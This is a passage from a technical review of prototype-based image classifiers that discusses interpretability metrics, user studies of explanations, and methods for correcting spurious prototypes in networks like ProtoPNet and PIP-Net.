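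Schlinge and colleagues found low consistency for ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, with PIP-Net slightly ahead, and concluded that a prototype usually corresponds to several parts. I would not put much weight on the numbers, because their version of the score averages a prototype's agreement over the parts. If that means all 15, a prototype that matched beaks perfectly and nothing else would score 1/15, or about 7%. Their pictures support the conclusion better, because a prototype's meaning often seems obvious from one picture but doesn't fit the training patch beside it.

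They also tried the pruning step that Chen and colleagues recommended for removing background prototypes. It removed about 108 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes and lowered accuracy by a percentage point, but the remaining prototypes overlapped the background about as much as before.

### A worked example of Coverage

Lin and Wright proposed two further scores when they introduced DAPL, the design with a separate attention head for each prototype of a species. Coverage combines the share of prototypes that match at least one body part (precision) with the share of body parts that at least one prototype matches (recall):

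$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} .$$

Suppose a species has ten prototypes. Five match the background, three match the wing, one matches the belly and one matches the beak. Precision is 5/10, and recall is 3/15 because the prototypes match only three of the 15 parts. Coverage is $2\times0.5\times0.2/0.7\approx0.29$. If the ten prototypes matched ten different parts, precision would be 1, recall 0.67 and Coverage 0.8.

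The other score, Diversity, is

$$1-\tfrac12(\text{redundancy}+\text{imbalance}).$$

Redundancy is the average overlap between the regions of prototypes that match the same part. Imbalance measures how unevenly the prototypes are spread over the parts, from 0 when the spread is even to nearly 1 when all the prototypes match the same part.

| Network on CUB, DenseNet-161 | Accuracy (%) | Coverage | Diversity |
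|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.1 | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.4 | 0.594 | 0.184 |
| PixPNet | 76.7 | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| DAPL | 81.6 | 0.589 | 0.277 |
| DAPL with background penalty | 81.7 | 0.596 | 0.427 |

DAPL has the best combination of scores and the highest accuracy. The background penalty, which needs outlines of the birds, accounts for most of its gain in Diversity. The scores also shift with the training settings. DAPL's Coverage varied between 0.43 and 0.60 when the weight of one penalty was changed.

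Coverage wrongly favours prototypes with large regions. Lin and Wright count a part as matched if the prototype's region covers at least a fifth of it, however far the region extends beyond the part. If every prototype's region were the entire bird, each prototype would match all 15 parts, and Coverage would be a perfect 1. Redundancy would be 1 and imbalance 0, so Diversity would be 0.5, higher than for any network in the table. A real network is unlikely to do this, because a threshold on the heat maps limits the size of the regions. But the same bias may partly explain PixPNet's low Coverage, since PixPNet is designed to keep its regions small.

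Lin and Wright repeated the comparison on FaceForensics++, a collection of genuine and manipulated videos of faces. Accuracy is evidently a poor indicator of whether the prototypes are on the face. ProtoPNet classified 93.2% of the test frames correctly, almost the same as DAPL, yet eight of the ten ProtoPNet prototypes in their example matched the background. Coverage was 0.288 for ProtoPNet and between 0.567 and 0.654 for DAPL without the background penalty.

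### How many prototypes it takes to guarantee a prediction

These tests all concern single prototypes, but a display could show each match it includes correctly and still leave out too many others. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, asked how many similarities a display must include to determine the prediction. They define an abductive latent explanation as a set of facts about a picture's latent patches and prototypes that guarantees the predicted class. The explanation is incomplete if another picture could fit all the same facts and get a different label.

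They illustrate this with a made-up network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor penguin gets 47 points and the royal penguin 115. A display with only the best match would show a royal beak with a similarity of 8, which implies that no other similarity is above 8. But a picture with similarities of 6 and 7 for the two emperor prototypes, and no other changes, would also fit that description. The network would then choose the emperor penguin, by 137 points to 115.

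Adding the second-best match, the neck patch at 3, is enough to guarantee the prediction, because no remaining similarity can be above 3. The emperor penguin can get at most $10\times3+10\times3+7\times3=81$ points, while the royal penguin gets at least $10\times8+5\times3=95$, even with no crest.

Soria and colleagues applied the same procedure to trained ProtoPNets, adding prototypes in order of similarity until no other class could win. On CUB, this took an average of 239 of the 2,000 prototypes. It took 78 on Oxford Pets, 25 on Stanford Cars and 9 on handwritten digits. ProtoPNet usually displays ten or fewer.

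They conclude that nearly all of the original explanations for these networks are misleading. The averages don't quite establish that for cars, where correctly classified pictures needed 12.3 prototypes on average and many could have needed fewer than ten. The guarantee is also demanding, because it must hold even if every prototype outside the display takes the value that most helps a rival class at the same time. Perhaps no real photograph could produce that combination, and a shorter display might be enough for every picture the network will ever receive. The large numbers for birds still fit a count by Schlinge and colleagues of the prototypes whose similarity was at least a tenth of the highest in the picture. They found 1,348 per bird picture in ProtoPNet, 168 in ProtoPool and 68 in PIP-Net.

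Soria and colleagues also tried to use geometry to shorten the explanations. Suppose a latent patch is 0.14 from one prototype, and that prototype is 0.50 from a second. By the triangle inequality, the patch must be between 0.36 and 0.64 from the second prototype, so their similarity must be between about 1.2 and 2.2. Stating one distance therefore limits many others. For correctly classified birds, this method still needed an average of 671 of the 98,000 pairs of patches and prototypes, which is too many for anyone to read.

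The original method worked only for networks that use ordinary distances. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, August 2026) extended it to several later designs, including a ProtoPNet variant whose prototypes are bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. The table gives the average number of prototypes needed when they are added in order of similarity.

| Network | CUB birds | Oxford Pets | Oxford Flowers |
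|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 99 | 199 |
| Gaussian variant | 95 | 63 | 257 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | – | – |
| TesNet | 58 | about 16 | 295 |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 131 | 135 |

On birds, every later design needs far fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet. PIP-Net's average of 18 is the closest to a display someone could read, though its users normally see about four. Its averages for pets and flowers fall to 30 and 103 if the explanation starts from the prototypes that have a weight for the predicted class, which determine that class's score. Soria and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's short explanations to its last layer, where most weights are zero and none are negative. Explanation length varies widely between pictures. For PIP-Net on birds, the standard deviation is 38, about twice the mean, so a few pictures must need very long explanations. Pruning the networks first would also shorten the explanations.

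The ten similarities that PixPNet sums account completely for the winning class's score, but they don't show that the other 199 classes scored lower. A user can see that from the list of class totals, but the list doesn't explain why those classes lost.

In the 2025 experiments, explanations used more prototypes for misclassified pictures than for correctly classified ones (352 against 217 on birds, and 141 against 12 on cars). Soria and colleagues suggest that a long explanation could be a warning that the network may be wrong.

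## Experiments with human users

Automatic scores can show that a prototype matches the same body part in every picture, but not that the match is useful to a person. To test usefulness, researchers ask people to rate explanations, predict what the network did, or tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Rudin's argument depends mostly on people being able to catch errors, since a judge or a radiologist has to know when to overrule the model. In almost all the experiments with prototype networks, participants give ratings or predictions instead, and most of them are online workers not chosen for their knowledge of birds.

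### When ratings and performance disagree

The newest experiment is in *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026). Its network assigns each position in a picture to one of 1,024 learned concepts and describes the whole picture with at most 16 of them. It reaches 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, within 0.2 points of its frozen DINOv2 backbone. But a user can't add up its evidence as in ProtoPNet, because a small transformer turns the concepts into the features the last layer uses.

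Pardyl and colleagues recruited 120 native English speakers through the website Clickworker and compared DisParQ with PIP-Net and with CFM, a concept dictionary built on a vision-language model. Each participant answered 42 questions without knowing which network a prototype came from. In half the questions, participants saw a prototype's example patches and rated how consistently the patches showed the same feature, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the other half, they also saw a new picture with four marked regions and chose the one they thought the network had matched to that prototype. Random guessing would be right at most 25% of the time.

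| Participants who found the matched region (%) | CUB birds | Stanford Cars | PartImageNet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 65.0 | 72.9 | 69.3 | 69.0 |
| PIP-Net | 63.6 | 63.6 | 53.2 | 60.1 |
| CFM | 50.0 | 56.7 | 48.6 | 51.5 |

With all three networks, people found the matched region much more often than chance, but their ratings predicted their accuracy poorly. On birds, they rated DisParQ's prototypes as significantly more consistent than PIP-Net's but found the matched region about equally often with both. On PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet pictures with labelled parts, they gave all three networks similarly low ratings but scored 16 points higher with DisParQ than with PIP-Net.

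This task tests whether people can predict where a prototype will match, not whether they know which class the match supports or whether the network's answer is right. DisParQ's regions never overlap, which may make the choice easier. The typical participant spent about 12 seconds on each question, far less than someone would spend on an important decision.

Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, collected only ratings. Their method lets a user split a PIP-Net prototype that mixes two features, such as a head and a wing. They showed 54 participants, 18 for each of three datasets, the ten prototypes that an algorithm picked as most mixed. Participants agreed that most of these were inconsistent (92% for birds, 86% for cars and 71% for pets). After sorting each prototype's patches into two groups, they judged between 80% and 88% of the split prototypes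 to be more consistent.

Because an algorithm chose the worst cases, these figures don't show how common mixed prototypes are. Only the users who had just sorted the patches judged the splits, and they may have been inclined to approve of the result. The disagreements between users may be more informative, since their groupings agreed 89% of the time on birds and 87% on cars but only 50% on pets. People can apparently see quite different things in the same prototype.

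### Clear prototypes with unconvincing matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, collected separate ratings of the prototypes themselves and of their resemblance to new pictures. They trained six prototype networks, all with a small ResNet-18 backbone, on birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. The participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test.

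In one task, workers saw two prototypes from different networks and chose those whose outline contained relevant, identifying parts of the subject. In another, they saw each prototype next to the region it matched in a new picture and chose the pairs that showed a similar thing. They could accept both options or neither. In a third task, they guessed the network's answer. The table shows five of the networks.

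| Network | Clear prototypes (%) | Similar matches (%) | Answers guessed correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |

Workers found nearly all of TesNet's prototypes clear but accepted fewer than half of its matches, and no other network did better. A user who saw only TesNet's prototypes would therefore overrate its explanations.

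Davoodi and colleagues give a plausible reason for the poor matches. A network classifies a picture correctly as long as the picture is closer to the right class's prototype than to any other, even if the match is poor. In an extreme case, they trained TesNet with one prototype for each of the seven animal groups. It was about 88% accurate, although its prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

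The workers may also have been strict. Davoodi and colleagues included ACE, which groups similar pieces of pictures into concepts but does not classify them. Workers accepted only 30.6% of the pairs that ACE had put in the same group, a lower share than for any of the prototype networks.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, had looked for the same gap by asking people to rate matches and comparing the ratings with the networks' own scores. For ProtoTree, they found almost no correlation (0.06). For ProtoPNet, they used ranks, where agreement would produce a negative correlation, and found −0.25 in one study and −0.52 in another. They took the lack of a significant result as a sign of a gap. But the reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, imply only about ten data points per study, and both correlations are negative, as agreement would produce. The ProtoPNet result is therefore inconclusive,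 and Davoodi and colleagues' experiment is the better evidence.

Ratings of usefulness were low as well. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) showed 15 people the prototypes for ten ImageNet classes, along with the class names. Participants rated only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's as fully useful. The researchers also asked which prototypes were redundant, but could not interpret the answers, since participants may have marked a meaningless prototype as non-redundant only because it resembled no other.

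### Guessing the network's answer

The same 15 people also guessed a class from its prototypes alone. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree. ProtoPNet's prototypes for a class all come from pictures of that class, and some of those for "snowmobile" show the whole vehicle. Many of the prototypes on a ProtoTree path come from other classes. The task therefore measures whether people can recognise an everyday object from pieces of it, not whether they can predict what either network would do with a new picture.

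In Davoodi and colleagues' third task, workers had to guess which class the network had predicted for a picture. They saw the picture with its ten highest-scoring prototypes, each with a relative score and a number that stood for its class. With ProtoPNet, they were right 96.0% of the time. But the instructions said that the prediction depends on how similar and how frequent the prototypes are, so workers could find the answer from the scores and class numbers without looking at the bird pictures.

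User tests of two later designs left out the scores. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), whose group includes Chen and Rudin, introduced ProtoConcepts in *This Looks Like Those*. Each prototype is a region of feature space instead of a single point. The user sees several training patches from the region, which should make it easier to work out what they have in common. For each of ten random test pictures of birds, the group showed the prototype matches for the network's two most probable species. About 50 Mechanical Turk workers per design chose the species they thought the network had predicted.

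Workers were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% of the time with ProtoPNet. The ProtoPNet result is not significantly better than the 50% expected by chance. The two designs classify images with similar accuracy, so the difference comes from what people could learn from the pictures.

For ProtoPNet, the result is far below the 96.0%, though the tasks also differ in other ways. People can follow the score sheet when they have it, but lay users seem to learn almost nothing from the pictures meant to give the scores meaning about which of two similar birds the network will choose.

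In *LucidPPN*, Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test of their design, which separates colour from shape and texture. Colour seemed to be a hidden factor in other networks' matches, because PIP-Net's accuracy on birds fell from 83.9% to 53.0% when they changed the hues. Sixty Clickworker participants, 30 per design, answered ten questions each. They predicted the network's choice correctly 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net. The evidence for a difference between the designs is thin (one-sided p = 0.044), but both groups clearly did better than chance.

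In both tests, the researchers had designed the winning display themselves. The LucidPPN test also used only pictures that both networks had classified correctly, so participants had no errors to detect.

Workers correctly guessed only 48.8% of ProtoPool's answers even when they could see its scores, probably because each prototype belongs to several classes and was shown with three class numbers. Davoodi and colleagues had restricted the task to pictures for which the top ten prototypes alone would give the network's usual answer. On birds, only 12% of ProtoPool's predictions met that condition, and keeping 100 of its 202 prototypes raised the share to just 39%. Most of ProtoPNet's predictions stayed the same with ten. Soria and colleagues, by contrast, counted the prototypes needed to guarantee a prediction and found that ProtoPNet needed more than ProtoPool. Each group trained its own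 networks, so the result may depend heavily on the training.

### Catching the network's errors

Only Kim and colleagues tested whether prototypes help people notice mistakes. They ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each. They tested BagNet, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and an ordinary black-box convolutional network with post-hoc explanations from GradCAM, a popular method for drawing heat maps. All four networks classified CUB birds, and the workers saw no species names.

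In the agreement task, a worker saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, the worker saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Accepted when the network was right (%) | Accepted when it was wrong (%) | Difference (points) | Picked the correct species when the network was right (%) |
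|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 | 54.5 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 | 45.6 |
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 | 71.2 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 | 33.8 |

Workers accepted more than half of the wrong predictions, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, meaning that people tend to believe an answer when they see a reason for it.

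GradCAM's leading score of 71.2% comes from pictures that the network classified correctly, so it doesn't show whether the heat maps help people catch errors. On those pictures the network's choice is the correct species, and a worker only has to pick which of the four heat maps suggests the most confidence. Workers whom Kim and colleagues asked directly for the network's choice scored almost the same, 69.2%. On pictures that the network got wrong, workers with GradCAM picked the correct species 26.4% of the time, no better than guessing. Kim and colleagues report no such figure for the prototype networks.

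The agreement task is a better test of error detection, and ProtoPNet did best on it. Its advantage over GradCAM may have other causes, though. The ProtoPNet workers had to rate the similarity of every match before judging the prediction, and their studies took 13.6 minutes on average, compared with 6.9 for GradCAM. They may have caught more errors because they looked more carefully. The explanations also came from different networks, which may have made different kinds of mistakes.

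ProtoTree's poor result shows that prototypes alone aren't enough. Kim and colleagues had shortened its explanations to the last two of up to ten decisions because people in pilot studies found the full path overwhelming. Workers understood the tree format well enough, scoring 86.5% on a simple practice tree, but they had trouble judging whether a prototype was present in the picture.

None of these studies included a condition without an explanation. Kim and colleagues reasoned that, because the species names were hidden, people in such a condition would have no basis for judging the predictions. In practice, however, a user would see at least the predicted species and perhaps a probability. None of the experiments shows that adding prototypes to this information helps people catch more errors.

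Workers were still willing to give up some accuracy for explanations. At the end of each study, Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a network without explanations would have to be before they would prefer it. The average answer was 6.2 points for a low-risk use such as identifying birds and 10.9 points for a high-risk one such as self-driving cars. Most estimates of the accuracy lost by using prototypes are smaller than these figures. But the question was hypothetical, and the workers had just accepted most of the network's mistakes. If explanations make users trust a network more without making them better at judging its predictions, users' willingness to give up accuracy for explanations is not a reason to provide them, especially when the stakes are high.

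### Prototypes for a black box

GradCAM produces heat maps, so Kim and colleagues' comparison varies the form of the explanation as well as the kind of network. A cleaner experiment would show people prototypes in both conditions, from an inherently interpretable network in one and from a post-hoc method in the other.

Post-hoc methods can also supply prototypes for ordinary classifiers. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) leaves a trained classifier's predictions unchanged, as EPIC does, and uses an image generator to produce pictures that strongly activate one feature at a time, which users see as prototypes. In tests with these pictures, unpaid volunteers did better than chance at multiple-choice questions about ImageNet pictures and less well on birds. People can evidently learn something from prototypes even when the classifier is an ordinary black box. If they learned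 as much from these as from ProtoPNet's, ProtoPNet's remaining advantage would be that its prototypes determine the prediction, and users cannot see that difference in faithfulness.

### Lay people as stand-ins for experts

Researchers disagree about whether birds are a good subject for these experiments. Kim and colleagues chose them because most people can't tell the species apart and so have to rely on the explanation. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues avoided them because judging a bird prototype takes expert knowledge. Davoodi and colleagues replied to Kim and colleagues that workers unfamiliar with 200 species can't be expected to identify the right one, but can say whether two marked regions show the same thing, since that only requires knowing what a bird is.

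Lay people seem adequate for rating similarity and predicting the network's answer, because those tasks are about the display and the network. An expert might still do better, because someone who knows that two sparrows differ in their crown stripe would look for it in the patches, while a lay user has to guess which of many small differences matters.

Using lay workers in place of experts is much harder to defend when the task is to catch errors. A bird expert can notice that the network has matched two heads with different markings and reject the answer, while a lay worker can only judge whether the explanation looks convincing. The workers may therefore have accepted so many wrong answers partly because they knew little about birds. But experts might also trust a plausible explanation over their own judgment, or ignore the prototypes and identify the bird themselves. To distinguish these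 possibilities, an experiment would have to give some experts the prediction alone and others the prediction with prototypes. Studies with clinicians come closer to this, and Kim and colleagues describe a test with bird experts as an ideal their own studies fall short of.

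## Experiments in correcting a prototype network

The accuracy comparisons mostly describe networks straight after training. Rudin argues that this misses a major benefit of interpretability, because people who understand a model can find its faults, fix them and improve its accuracy. With a black box and a separate explanation, they would have two models to troubleshoot. Her main example, work on the New York power grid, used accounting data, inspection records and free-text trouble tickets, not images.

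A fair test on images would start with flaws that arose naturally, let people correct them, put the same amount of corrective work into an ordinary network, and measure both networks' accuracy on new pictures. Each published experiment does only part of this.

### Finding a bad prototype

Test accuracy may not reveal a bad prototype, because even correct classifications can rely on spurious ones (Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues, 2022, *But that's not why*). Somebody therefore has to look at the prototypes. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, show the user several training pictures that a prototype matches best, with the matching region marked. A background prototype matches sky or branches, a prototype for a scanner mark may match an area outside the patient's body, and a mixed prototype matches heads in some pictures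 and wings in others.

Lay people can recognise background quickly, without any knowledge of bird species. In the bird experiment, groups of ten online participants decided whether each marked patch covered part of a bird or only background. They took about six seconds per picture and agreed 96% of the time.

Mixed prototypes are harder to find among hundreds of candidates. Michalski and colleagues use an algorithm that searches each prototype for separate groups of similar patches and ranks the prototypes by how much their groups differ.

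A prototype that looks bad may still be useful. For example, water in the background makes a seabird more likely, and whether a network should use that clue depends on where people will take their photographs.

### Forbidding a patch

The simplest correction is to delete the prototype by setting its weights to zero, as *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* describes for fracture and skin images. This fails if the remaining prototypes are no better. Bontempelli and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet with two prototypes per species on pictures with coloured squares added, and both prototypes of one species matched the square. When they added a penalty to make the two differ, one still matched the square and the other matched something useless.

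Their method, ProtoPDebug, retrains the network instead. When a user rejects a match, it cuts out the marked region, computes its features and adds them to a set $F_y$ of forbidden patches for species $y$. Users can also approve good patches, which go into a set $V_y$. Retraining adds two terms to ProtoPNet's usual objective:

$$\frac{\lambda_f}{K}\sum_{y}\ \max_{p\in P_y,\,f\in F_y} s(p,f)\;-\;\frac{\lambda_r}{K}\sum_{y}\ \min_{p\in P_y,\,v\in V_y} s(p,v).$$

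Here $K$ is the number of species, $P_y$ contains the prototypes of species $y$, and $s$ is ProtoPNet's similarity score. The "max" term penalises the prototype closest to a forbidden patch. Moving that prototype from a squared distance of 0.01 to 1 lowers its similarity from 4.6 to 0.7. The "min" term keeps the prototypes close to approved patches, so that the network keeps good features while it loses bad ones.

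Bontempelli and colleagues first tested this on five species. The training pictures of three species contained coloured squares, and the test pictures had none. After they forbade one example of each square, the network did as well as a ProtoPNet trained without squares. IAIA-BL, which penalises prototypes for matching pixels that an annotator has marked as irrelevant, did worse even with annotations for every training picture. Forbidding a patch affects every picture in which it appears, while an annotation covers only one.

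They then turned to natural backgrounds. They selected the 20 CUB species for which learning from the background did the most harm, and corrected the worst five. The original prototypes matched branches and sky. After the first correction, one species' prototype moved to the sea, and it took a second correction before participants accepted every prototype. The average F1 score for the five species, which combines missed birds and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.56 to 0.62 in the May 2022 preprint and to 0.69 in the final version. (On chest X-rays, it rose from 0.26 to 0.54.)

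This is a large gain on real confounds, but Bontempelli and colleagues chose the species to make the problem as severe as possible. They also switched off projection because it pulled prototypes back towards the confounds, so users can't trace the corrected prototypes to exact training patches.

### Replacing prototypes for all 200 species

Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, used all of CUB and added nothing artificial to the images. Online workers rated 700 matches between prototypes and pictures on a scale from 1 to 5, mostly by how much of the highlighted area was on the bird. The researchers trained a second network on 500 of these ratings to predict which of two matches people would prefer, and it was right 90% of the time.

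Their method, R3, uses this second network to score every prototype. It replaces the worst with randomly chosen patches that score well, shifts mediocre ones towards better patches, and then retrains the whole classifier. The table also includes the ordinary networks that Chen and colleagues trained in 2019.

| Accuracy on CUB (%) | ProtoPNet | After new prototypes | After retraining | Ordinary network (2019) |
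|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.6 | 50.4 | 79.6 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 78.7 | 58.1 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.5 | 56.4 | 80.3 | – |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.6 | 54.7 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 79.5 | 82.2 |

Accuracy fell sharply when the prototypes changed, because the rest of the network had adapted to the old ones. After retraining, accuracy was 0.8 to 2.0 points higher than at the start on four backbones and 0.3 points lower on DenseNet-161. On average, the share of the prototypes' activation that fell on the bird rose from 73% to 87%.

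This is the best evidence for Rudin's claim on images, since the flaws arose naturally and the test covered every species. But the corrected networks also had more training, and the main comparison doesn't include a ProtoPNet that had the extra training but kept its old prototypes. Even if the whole gain came from better prototypes, it closed only about 40% of the gap to the ordinary ResNet-34 and none of the gap to DenseNet-161.

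### Choosing another model of equal accuracy

Retraining is slow and may bring the flaw back. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues avoid retraining by computing many models that perform nearly equally well in advance and letting the user choose among them. Finding every good ProtoPNet would be impractical because the backbone has millions of weights and a non-convex loss, so their method, Proto-RSet, keeps one trained backbone and its prototypes fixed and varies only the last layer.

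Fitting the last layer is then a convex problem with best weights $w^*$. Near them, the training loss is approximately

$$L(w)\approx L(w^*)+\tfrac12 (w-w^*)^{\top}H(w-w^*),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The weights with a loss of at most $\theta$ therefore form an ellipsoid:

$$(w-w^*)^{\top}H(w-w^*)\le 2\bigl(\theta-L(w^*)\bigr).$$

For a ProtoPNet with 400,000 last-layer weights, $H$ would have 160 billion entries. Donnelly and colleagues let each prototype count only towards its own class, which reduces the last layer to 2,000 weights and $H$ to 4 million entries.

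Deleting prototype $j$ means requiring $w_j=0$, which cuts a flat slice through the ellipsoid. The slice is a smaller ellipsoid, so the user can go on deleting. By standard algebra, the lowest loss on the slice exceeds $L(w^*)$ by

$$\frac{(w_j^*)^2}{2\,(H^{-1})_{jj}} .$$

If removing a prototype would increase the loss by more than $\theta-L(w^*)$, even after the other weights are adjusted, every model in the set needs that prototype, and the program tells the user. A prototype with a large weight may still be removable if others can compensate for its loss. In one example, deleting a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. In a skin-lesion network, the program blocked one deletion, and overriding the block cut accuracy from 70.4% to 57.9%.

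This applies the general Rashomon set argument to one layer, so it doesn't show that good interpretable alternatives to a black box exist. The guarantee is also only approximate and applies to training loss. But deleting up to 100 random prototypes left test accuracy unchanged or slightly higher. Computing the set took under 20 minutes on each of 18 combinations of dataset and backbone, and each deletion took at most a few seconds.

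Donnelly and colleagues also ran a user study. They added coloured squares, a different colour for each species, to the training pictures of 100 bird species but not to the validation pictures. Thirty-one online participants removed the prototypes that focused on squares. The researchers then made the same deletions with other methods.

| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in validation accuracy (points) |
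|---|---|---|
| Deletion alone | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Deletion and refitting the last layer | 8.4 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug and far more predictable. Its advantage over refitting the last layer was smaller, but refitting only penalises the unwanted weights, so "deleted" prototypes can keep some influence. ProtoPDebug's corrections were also incomplete. With feedback from one participant who had found all the clear cases, 6.3% of its prototypes still focused on squares, compared with 0.5% for Proto-RSet.

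The participants were a favourable sample, because the researchers had rejected 20 of 51 submissions for finding too few bad prototypes or deleting too many good ones. The remaining participants deleted an average of 81 prototypes, although the researchers had counted only 27 of the 1,509 as clearly bad.

Removing the flaw did not make the network more accurate, which is the important result for Rudin's claim. A prototype for an orange square has little to match in a picture without one, so deleting it changes few predictions. The damage probably came earlier, when the backbone could learn to detect squares instead of the features of those 100 species. A new last layer can't supply the missing features. ProtoPDebug may have recovered fully in its own test with squares because Bontempelli and colleagues had frozen the pretrained backbone, so it never adapted to the squares.

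### Splitting a mixed prototype

Deletion is a poor remedy for a prototype that matches both heads and wings, since both may be useful. YoursProtoP, the method that Michalski and colleagues built on PIP-Net, splits such a prototype in three steps:

1. It copies the prototype's channel and its last-layer weights.
2. A user or an algorithm sorts example patches into two groups, A and B.
3. It trains only the two copies, one on each group.

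The loss is $-\log p_A$ for a patch in group A and $-\log p_B$ for one in group B, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the activations of the two copies. Because PIP-Net applies a softmax across channels, raising one copy's activation lowers the other's. Another term keeps both activations low on patches that belong to other prototypes. The method then refits the last-layer weights of the two copies.

On CUB, splitting ten prototypes raised their purity, the share of example patches that show the most common body part, from 0.84 to 0.90. Accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The algorithm chose the groups for this measurement, so the gain in purity isn't a direct result of user feedback. In the separate user study, people took six to ten minutes on average to sort the patches.

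The explanations became clearer, while accuracy stayed the same. On FunnyBirds, however, a synthetic dataset of birds assembled from 26 parts, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased. Splitting also works only if the backbone's features already distinguish the two groups, because the backbone stays frozen.

### Correcting an ordinary network

Developers can correct ordinary networks too. The usual test is Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. Most water birds appear on water, so a network can learn the background instead of the bird. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the network does worst.

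In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), an ordinary network trained without the rare combinations had a worst-group accuracy of only 38.4%. Yet networks trained on pictures with backgrounds reached close to 94% when tested on pictures without backgrounds. They had learned the birds' features but weren't relying on them enough. Retraining the last layer on balanced data can make a network rely on them more, much as Proto-RSet reweights prototypes, but someone has to know about the background and label the groups first.

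Other corrections use the network's internal workings. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) uses attributions, the kind of calculation behind saliency maps, and reports that ten cleaned pictures were enough to substantially reduce a ResNet-34's reliance on the background. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) found that neutralising ten background-related components raised worst-group accuracy in every model tested. These flaws were also planted, and the results can't be compared directly with those of ProtoPDebug or Proto-RSet, which used different data. IAIA-BL doesn't provide a comparison with ordinary networks either, because it corrects only a ProtoPNet, using pixel annotations.

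*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) comes closer to a shared test. In six sessions, computer science graduate students marked spurious concepts in PIP-Net and in a concept bottleneck model, using Waterbirds and one other dataset. But both models display concepts, so the study doesn't compare prototypes with saliency maps.

Prototypes therefore seem more useful for finding a flaw than for repairing it. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) finds flaws without prototypes. It edits pictures, for example by replacing the background or removing an overlay, and measures how far each kind of edit moves the network's scores compared with edits known to be irrelevant. It then retrains the network on the edited pictures. Someone or something has to propose the right edit, whereas a prototype can reveal a scanner mark that nobody had thought of. But an edit can expose compression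 artefacts, which a ProtoPNet's boxes can't isolate.

Rudin's team improved its predictions partly by correcting the data, which can also help an ordinary network. A hospital could use a prototype network to discover a scanner mark, remove the mark from its images and train an ordinary classifier on them. But the hospital would then have no prototypes to show whether the new classifier had learned a different shortcut.

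### What stays in the backbone

Deleting a prototype does not remove the information it detected from the backbone. Proto-RSet and YoursProtoP leave the backbone unchanged, and ProtoPDebug's experiments froze it, so the backbone produces the same features for a picture with an orange square before and after the correction. R3 retrains the backbone, but with ProtoPNet's original objective, which still rewards any shortcut that helps on the training pictures.

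Background information left in the network is harmless if no remaining prototype responds to it, but a latent patch over a bird's head can also contain information about the water around it. A head prototype could therefore still raise the score for seabirds when the bird is on water, even after the user has deleted every background prototype, and the user would see only a box around a head. Researchers could check for this by moving the same birds to new backgrounds after the correction and measuring how much their similarities to the remaining prototypes change.

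## Studies in medical imaging

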